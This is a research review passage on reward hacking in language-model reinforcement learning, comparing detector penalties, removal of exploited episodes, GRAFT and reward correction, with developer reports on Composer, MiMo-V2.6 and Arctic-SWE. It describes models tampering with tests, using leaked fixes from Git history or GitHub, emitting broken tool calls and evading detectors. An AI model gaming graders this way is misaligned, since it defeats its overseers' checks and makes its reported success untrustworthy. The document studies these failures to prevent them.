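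When exploited episodes are removed, exploiting remains advantageous at any solve rate. A caught exploit brings no penalty, while a missed one keeps its full reward and is reinforced in any group that contains failures. Across the detectors tested in December, exploitation passed 20% in four runs with removal and one run with penalties. However, at the same detector accuracy, the model's skill ended 2.3 percentage points higher with removal than with penalties. In one failed run, the detector removed more than half of the batch, so the few exploits it missed had more influence on each update.

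These calculations assume that detectors make random errors, which a model can't learn to exploit because they have no pattern. Real detectors make systematic errors. Wong and colleagues tried two detectors, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and a large language model acting as judge. When either one was used to penalise exploits, the model still learned to exploit in most runs. Simulated detectors with random errors did as well or better, even at 70% accuracy, which was no higher than the real detectors' accuracy.

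A stored log may come from a model that had already adapted to an old detector. In three runs that trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% on the same answers. If a run trained against a judge, a developer can't assume that a different judge will re-score its log reliably.

Wong and colleagues got better results by setting the detector to flag more answers, using easier problems, and either choosing a stronger judge or combining the activation classifier with removal. They tested these changes in two other settings. In one, a model giving medical advice earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in the other, a model writing biographies could score well by inventing facts. The improved judge cut exploitation by 23 percentage points in the medical setting, to the level of a model trained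 without the loophole, and by 86 points in the biographies. The improved activation classifier worked about as well on medical advice but cut invented facts by only 9 points.

### Graded penalties

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, score each answer by how strongly the model's activations resemble a pattern for taking shortcuts. The further an answer scores above the group's average, the more reward it loses. Answers below the average get no bonus, because a bonus would teach the model to lower its score.

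They apply the penalty before GRPO compares the answers in the group. In the four-answer example, halving the exploit's reward first gives it an advantage of +0.30 and the honest answer +1.51. Halving the exploit's advantage afterwards gives +0.50 and +1.00, so the honest answer gains nothing. If the exploit had a negative advantage, halving that advantage would weaken the push against the exploit.

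A score relative to the group is less useful when every answer in the log exploits the loophole, because the rule can then penalise only the answers that score above the others.

Wu and Tang also studied why models go back to exploiting. Their two small models tampered with the tests from the start, without much success, then worked honestly for about 15 steps, then returned to tampering, this time with a method that worked. They repeated the training with a cap on how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 shortened the honest period. A detector that wrongly removes correct answers has much the same effect as this cap.

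Problem difficulty matters for the same reason. In the LeetCode testbed with no detector, all runs on the hard problems ended up exploiting the loophole, compared with 60% on an easier set. A re-scored log with few honest successes may therefore need easier problems added, whichever label the exploits get.

### Removal before reinforcement learning: Countdown-Code

Removal worked much better when the exploits were in a fixed set of examples that a model would be trained to imitate. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues tested this on a number puzzle in *Countdown-Code* (March 2026). The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass by changing the problem or the test.

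They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the flawed test. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were exploits. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions and continued with reinforcement learning against the same flawed test. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to exploit the flaw. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them, but with the fine-tuning it exploited the flaw on 96% of test problems.

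When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploited examples before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, exploitation stayed near zero throughout. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any method they tried. Removal worked only because this model didn't find the exploit by itself, as the flawed test was still in place. In the LeetCode testbed, Qwen3-4B did find the loophole, starting from a rate of 0.09%, and removal had to work against a model that kept producing new exploits.

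Cleaning the data also has to be thorough. Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits, and trained three models of about 3 billion parameters each on them. Even with 5%, exploitation during reinforcement learning levelled off at about 19%, 40% and 80% in the three models.

The fine-tuned model was also trained with penalties, so that an exploit earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead of 1, while a failure earned 0. All three penalties brought exploitation below 20%, with larger ones working better, and honest performance kept improving. This is surprising because an exploit still earned more than a failure. It worked partly because each episode is scored relative to the others in its group. In a group with one right answer and two wrong ones, an exploit has an advantage of −0.15 if it earns 0.25, against +0.70 if it earns 0.75. But if the exploit is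 the only success, dividing by the standard deviation gives it +1.73 at any of these rewards. Partial penalties therefore depend on the model solving the same problems honestly, which this model could often do.

Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering stored data where possible, because each example needs a reliable check only once. A penalty needs a detector running throughout training, although in this puzzle the detector only has to compare the files before and after. A developer who has re-scored the log has already done the one-time check.

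### Training exploits into parameters that are later deleted: GRAFT

Penalising or dropping flagged episodes rewards the model for exploiting in ways the detector misses. Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT (October 2026) to avoid this by never using the detector to change a reward.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete. In Qwen3-8B, the two sets together add about 0.7% to the number of parameters. Training then works as follows:

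1. The model answers with both sets switched on, and the flawed grader scores the answers as usual.
2. Unflagged answers update both sets.
3. Flagged answers update only the deletable set, with a gradient twice as large. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly, and the detector would in effect be lowering its reward.
4. In some updates, which Ward and colleagues call anchor updates, the deletable set is switched off and the kept set trains alone, ideally on problems without a loophole.
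5. At the end, the developer deletes the deletable set.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on the Countdown-Code puzzle with Qwen3-8B. After supervised training on data that included a few exploits, the model exploited on 4.7% of attempts, in several different ways, only one of which the detector recognised. With a penalty on detected exploits, the model stopped using that kind but used another on about 26% of attempts, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer with only this detector would think the penalised model had stopped exploiting. When Ward and colleagues chose the best conventionally trained model using only the measurements such a developer would have, it exploited on 28% of attempts.

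While training with GRAFT, the model used the recognised exploit on up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, it used exploits of any kind on 1.6% of attempts, averaged over eight seeds. It also solved at least 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before training. Adding both sets but letting every answer update both left the exploit rate at about 22%, so most of the benefit came from separating the flagged answers.

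The other exploits probably never spread because the model was already earning full reward from the recognised one. Ward and colleagues suggest two further explanations, though they describe their evidence for both as limited. The deletable set may make undetected exploits likely enough that they cause only small updates, or it may absorb most of what the model learns from them.

In six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, penalties and removal both left the model using undetected exploits almost exclusively. GRAFT led to less exploitation than any alternative. When Ward and colleagues lowered the share of detectable exploits that the detector caught from 100% to 10%, GRAFT still led to less exploitation than penalties at every level, but often to worse performance on the real task. Its results also depended on which exploits were detectable. In one task, swapping the detectable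 and undetectable forms raised GRAFT's exploit rate to about 60%.

Useful skills can also end up in the deletable set, because honest answers update both sets. Without the anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy tasks. If the model exploits on every attempt, GRAFT has no honest answers to learn from, so a log containing only exploits would help it as little as it would help the other methods.

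Ward and colleagues also applied the idea to stored episodes, which is closer to the case of a re-scored log. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks in a terminal. Half of the recordings were exploits, and they labelled only a fifth of those. They tested the model on 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told it to exploit the grader. Without fine-tuning, the model did so on about 30% of tasks, as did a model trained on data from which every exploit had been removed. The GRAFT model never did, and it solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on the clean data. Without that prompt, the models trained with most methods exploited the grader on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the differences were unclear. Removing only the labelled fifth of the exploits was one of the exceptions and left a higher rate. Each method had a single training run.

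This approach can't remove an exploit that a model's ordinary weights have already learned, because deleting those weights would also delete everything else the model has learned. A developer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint, add the two sets of neurons and train on the re-scored log from there. Nobody has tried this with a model's own log.

### Correcting the reward after an exploit has spread

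The reinforcement learning tests of LeetCode penalties, Countdown-Code and GRAFT all applied their interventions from the first step, when the model rarely or never exploited the loophole. They show how well each intervention prevents a model from learning to exploit, which is only indirect evidence about a model that already does.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, corrected the reward late. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, using a test program with three known loopholes. By step 180 the model was exploiting them on about 40% of attempts. They copied the model at that point and continued training the copies under different rewards.

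With the complete, accurate tests, the exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. Fully correct solutions recovered to nearly half of all answers. The accurate tests gave exploits little or no credit but no extra penalty, so correcting the reward was enough to suppress them. But the model wrote new answers throughout, and it could still solve many problems. In the original run, the share of answers passing the accurate tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and fell to 12% by the end, so a later correction would have had fewer passing answers to reinforce.

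After 80 steps with the accurate tests, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model back to the flawed tests. Exploitation returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that rate in the original run. The model may have kept much of what it had learned about the exploit. A simpler contributing factor is that it was still exploiting on 3% of attempts when the loophole reopened, whereas a model that has never used the exploit has to discover it first.

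A separate measurement supports the first explanation. At each stage, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of exploited solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and why. Before the correction, its answers showed a clear understanding of all three points for 74% of the solutions. After the correction, this figure was still about 73%, though the exploit rate had fallen sharply. The figure for understanding dropped to about 15% only in a copy trained on random rewards, which is not a remedy because random rewards don't teach the task.

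In three other copies, the researchers closed two of the three loopholes and left one open. Within 60 steps, the model was exploiting the remaining loophole on 49% to 61% of attempts, more than its total rate before the change. The counselling model of Baldo and colleagues also found new habits to exploit after they retrained its grader. A developer who repairs a loophole in one set of tasks should check the others for it before training continues, because the model could return to exploiting it within a few dozen steps if it is still open elsewhere.

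## What developers did in real training runs: Composer, MiMo and Arctic-SWE

Beigi and colleagues corrected the reward in a test they had built, where they already knew the loopholes. Developers of larger coding models have had to deal with loopholes that turned up during training. Cursor, Xiaomi and a team led by Snowflake have described such cases in enough detail to compare. All three repaired the grader or the tasks and then trained on new episodes. None describes re-scoring old episodes and training on them again.

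### Composer: broken tool calls and unwritten edits

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns their responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users.

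Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to emit invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative examples.

Discarding broken calls made them more common, even though a discarded episode causes no update. Probabilities have to sum to 1, so when training pushes honest failures down, everything else goes up. Suppose a model can succeed, fail honestly or break its tool call, where success earns +1, honest failure earns −1 and broken calls are discarded. The table shows the average push on each behaviour.

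| Task | Broken calls | Success | Honest failure | Broken call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (10% success, 70% failure, 20% broken) | Discarded | +0.16 | −0.28 | +0.12 |
| Hard | Counted as −1 | +0.18 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Easy (70% success, 10% failure, 20% broken) | Discarded | +0.28 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Easy | Counted as −1 | +0.42 | −0.14 | −0.28 |

With discarding, broken calls grow only on the hard task, which matches what Cursor saw. The effect would disappear if the trainer compared several answers to the same prompt, because the advantages of the remaining answers would average to zero. Cursor doesn't name its algorithm, but a user's request normally gets one answer, so the trainer probably doesn't have several to compare.

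A developer who re-scored only the episodes used in training would miss this exploit, because the trainer discarded the episodes in which it occurred.

In the second exploit, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Without a fix, the editing rate would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, but doesn't describe the change.

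Re-scoring would have helped less here. Cursor could apply a new formula to the recorded user responses, but the log can't show how a user would have responded to an edit Composer didn't make.

Cursor has another reason not to train on old episodes. Jackson and colleagues say that the short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Even then, their objective is noisy and needs large batches, and they expect off-policy data to make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. If Cursor shipped a checkpoint every five hours and found an exploit after a week, the oldest affected episodes would come from a checkpoint about 33 versions behind the current one. New episodes arrive constantly, so correcting the old ones would gain little.

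Cursor also argues that real users make exploits harder to get away with, so that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". But both of these exploits targeted the step that turns users' responses into rewards, which may not count a user's annoyance.

Training appears to have continued from the current weights after both fixes, since Cursor mentions no rollback. Cursor doesn't report how long either exploit lasted, how common broken calls became or how quickly they declined. It later reported unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5 too, which it attributed to training on many more synthetic tasks.

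### MiMo-V2.6: exploits rewritten as examples

Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.02 trillion parameters. About two thirds of their reinforcement learning tasks involved coding. In early experiments, the models tended to exploit the graders, most often by finding a published fix. For example, when the task was to repair an import error in pytest, a testing tool, the model installed a newer release and read its source code.

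Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples. For each one, MiMo reflected on the faulty reasoning, rewrote the turn where it went wrong and continued with actions that fitted the task. The rewritten turn still shows the original mistake and explicitly corrects it. Xiaomi added these examples to mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model trains on recordings of agents along with text, code and other data.

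Rewriting episodes comes closer to reusing old exploited episodes than anything else in the three accounts. Unlike a corrected reward, which only discourages the exploit, a rewritten episode also shows the model what it should have done. That matters most when the log has few honest successes. Xiaomi reports that the examples improved the model's alignment, but doesn't give the number of examples or a comparison without them. It also doesn't say whether the model trained on the tokens that contain the original mistake.

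Xiaomi then cleaned the tasks by removing build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution. It also cut each project's Git history, the record of all changes to the code, at the commit where the task starts, and restricted network access. Next, a "hack agent" searched the tasks for remaining exploits, starting from the ones seen in early experiments, and found many that had never come up in training. Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and searching until the agent found no working exploit in any environment.

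During the final run, a grading agent compared the answers in each group that had both passes and failures. If the agent confirmed that an answer relied on a leaked solution, it set that answer's reward to zero before the trainer calculated the group's mean and advantages, so the wrong reward never affected the weights.

Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of episodes throughout training. Each update used about 25,000 episodes, so up to 500 per update could have been confirmed exploits, and any exploit the grader missed kept its reward. Xiaomi also audited episodes offline and used the findings to clean the tasks further. By then, the model could already have been trained on those episodes. The report doesn't mention re-scoring them or undoing their updates, and it doesn't give the number of exploits the grader missed.

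Xiaomi does replay some stored episodes, but to avoid waiting for slow tasks to produce their first results. The trainer can fill the first batch after a start or a crash with episodes it already has. After a crash, these must be recent enough to meet a staleness limit. The run's staleness setting was four updates, lower than either limit in the replay experiments. The restarts that Xiaomi lists came from hardware, network and memory failures, not from exploits.

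### Arctic-SWE: reward for output that the software had repaired

An agent's tool calls must follow an exact format, but the software around the model often tolerates mistakes. It may send the model a hint and let it retry, or a parser may quietly repair the call. If the agent then solves the task, the trainer rewards the malformed output along with everything else. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Arctic-SWE* that this could ruin a long training run.

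They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, for many epochs (passes through the data) on 160 bug-fixing tasks that it could already solve at least once in four tries. With a sound training set-up, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them. The table shows the results as they tightened the rules.

| Rule for malformed output | Average reward |
|---|---|
| A public recipe that lets the agent continue after a hint | Rose to about 70%, collapsed by epoch 11 |
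| An invalid tool call ends the episode with a reward of 0 | Levelled off at 74.5%, began to collapse at epoch 42 |
| The raw output also has to be valid | Held around 80%, peaked at 87.3%, no collapse |
| The same rule, plus fixes to the training system | 93.0% over epochs 100–150, 95.8% over epochs 200–230 |

The second rule failed because it checked calls after the parser had repaired them. Liu and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of malformed output to test this. Six got past the second rule, while the check on raw output rejected all 13. Four public training frameworks ran a command for most of the flaws they were tested on. Some repairs changed the command. If a call contained the same parameter twice, every public parser for that format kept the last value, so a call listing files could delete a folder instead.

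The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. When the researchers repeated the earlier versions with the system fixes, training under the second rule collapsed again, but a run labelled the raw-output check stayed below 60%. The system fixes, which made the generating and training software match more closely and reduced stale data, account for much of the final gain.

Each rule had its own training run, so the results show what happens when a developer restarts with a better reward, but not whether the stricter check could help a collapsed model recover. The paper doesn't mention re-scoring any episodes, although a developer could apply the stricter check to logged episodes if the logs include the raw output. Parsed calls alone wouldn't be enough, because the parser would have removed the evidence.

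In later runs, malformed or cut-off output earned −1, while a genuine attempt that failed earned 0. The reason is similar to Cursor's, namely that giving up early should never score better than trying and failing.

The paper also describes a loophole like the one Xiaomi found. Many tasks came with the project's full Git history, which included the fix. In a run with a 9-billion-parameter model and no safeguard, the share of episodes that looked at history after the task's starting point rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Liu and colleagues removed the history. They argue, without testing the claim, that a developer can correct an inflated test score by tightening the test, but "a policy that has learned to retrieve has to be retrained". Beigi and colleagues' model nearly stopped exploiting its loophole without a restart, but it quickly relapsed, which is a reason to prefer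 retraining.

The best evidence for restarting with a repaired grader comes from another experiment in the same paper. On 5,351 of 17,861 tasks, a plausible but wrong patch could earn full reward. The developers strengthened the tests for most of these and trained two copies of the model on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real bug fixes, the copy trained with the new tests solved 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other copy's best score in its first 350 steps was 55.5%. Most of the paper's comparisons use a single random seed.

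The old tests also distorted which tasks the model practised. The trainer permanently retires a task once all eight attempts in a group succeed. By step 250, it had retired 40.9% of tasks under the old tests and 29.0% under the new ones. Many of the extra retirements were probably due to false successes. A developer who re-scored the log could find those tasks and put them back into training, even if the old episodes were too stale to train on.

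### Other reports from 2026

A brief search for other technical reports from 2026 found none that describes re-scoring stored training episodes after a grader bug. Two reports on large runs describe repairs similar to those above. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42.84% of the rewarded episodes on one family of coding tasks in an early run had used leaked solutions. The team removed the leaks and protected the test files. They also had reward collapses on office tasks because a judge model penalised invalid tool calls too lightly. After they made such calls end the episode with zero reward and made other fixes, training stayed stable from step 170 to step 270.

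In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents across 147 environments and merged 305 fixes during the run. Every one to three days, they searched the logs of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. One useful sign of a loophole was a cluster of identical scores. For example, when agents had to build a WebAssembly interpreter (a program that runs a kind of compiled code), 53 of 225 sessions scored exactly 28.74, the score for printing "error" every time.

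Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the graded program from the logged edits for the three best sessions in each environment. This method could also recover missing files for re-scoring when a sandbox is gone, but they describe using it only to look for exploits. Their fixes applied to new episodes, and the agent sometimes found another exploit. After they removed the Git history from one environment, the agent downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

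Two smaller studies did go back over stored outputs. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) re-scored its evaluation results, not training episodes, after finding that its scorer had marked some models 19 to 30 percentage points too low. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) searched five old training logs after finding two loopholes in its grader. It looked for tricks that could have exploited them, such as printing a fake line of passed tests, and found none. The reward curves also had no sudden jump. The researchers repaired the grader for later runs and began saving every episode in full, with a hash to reveal any later change.
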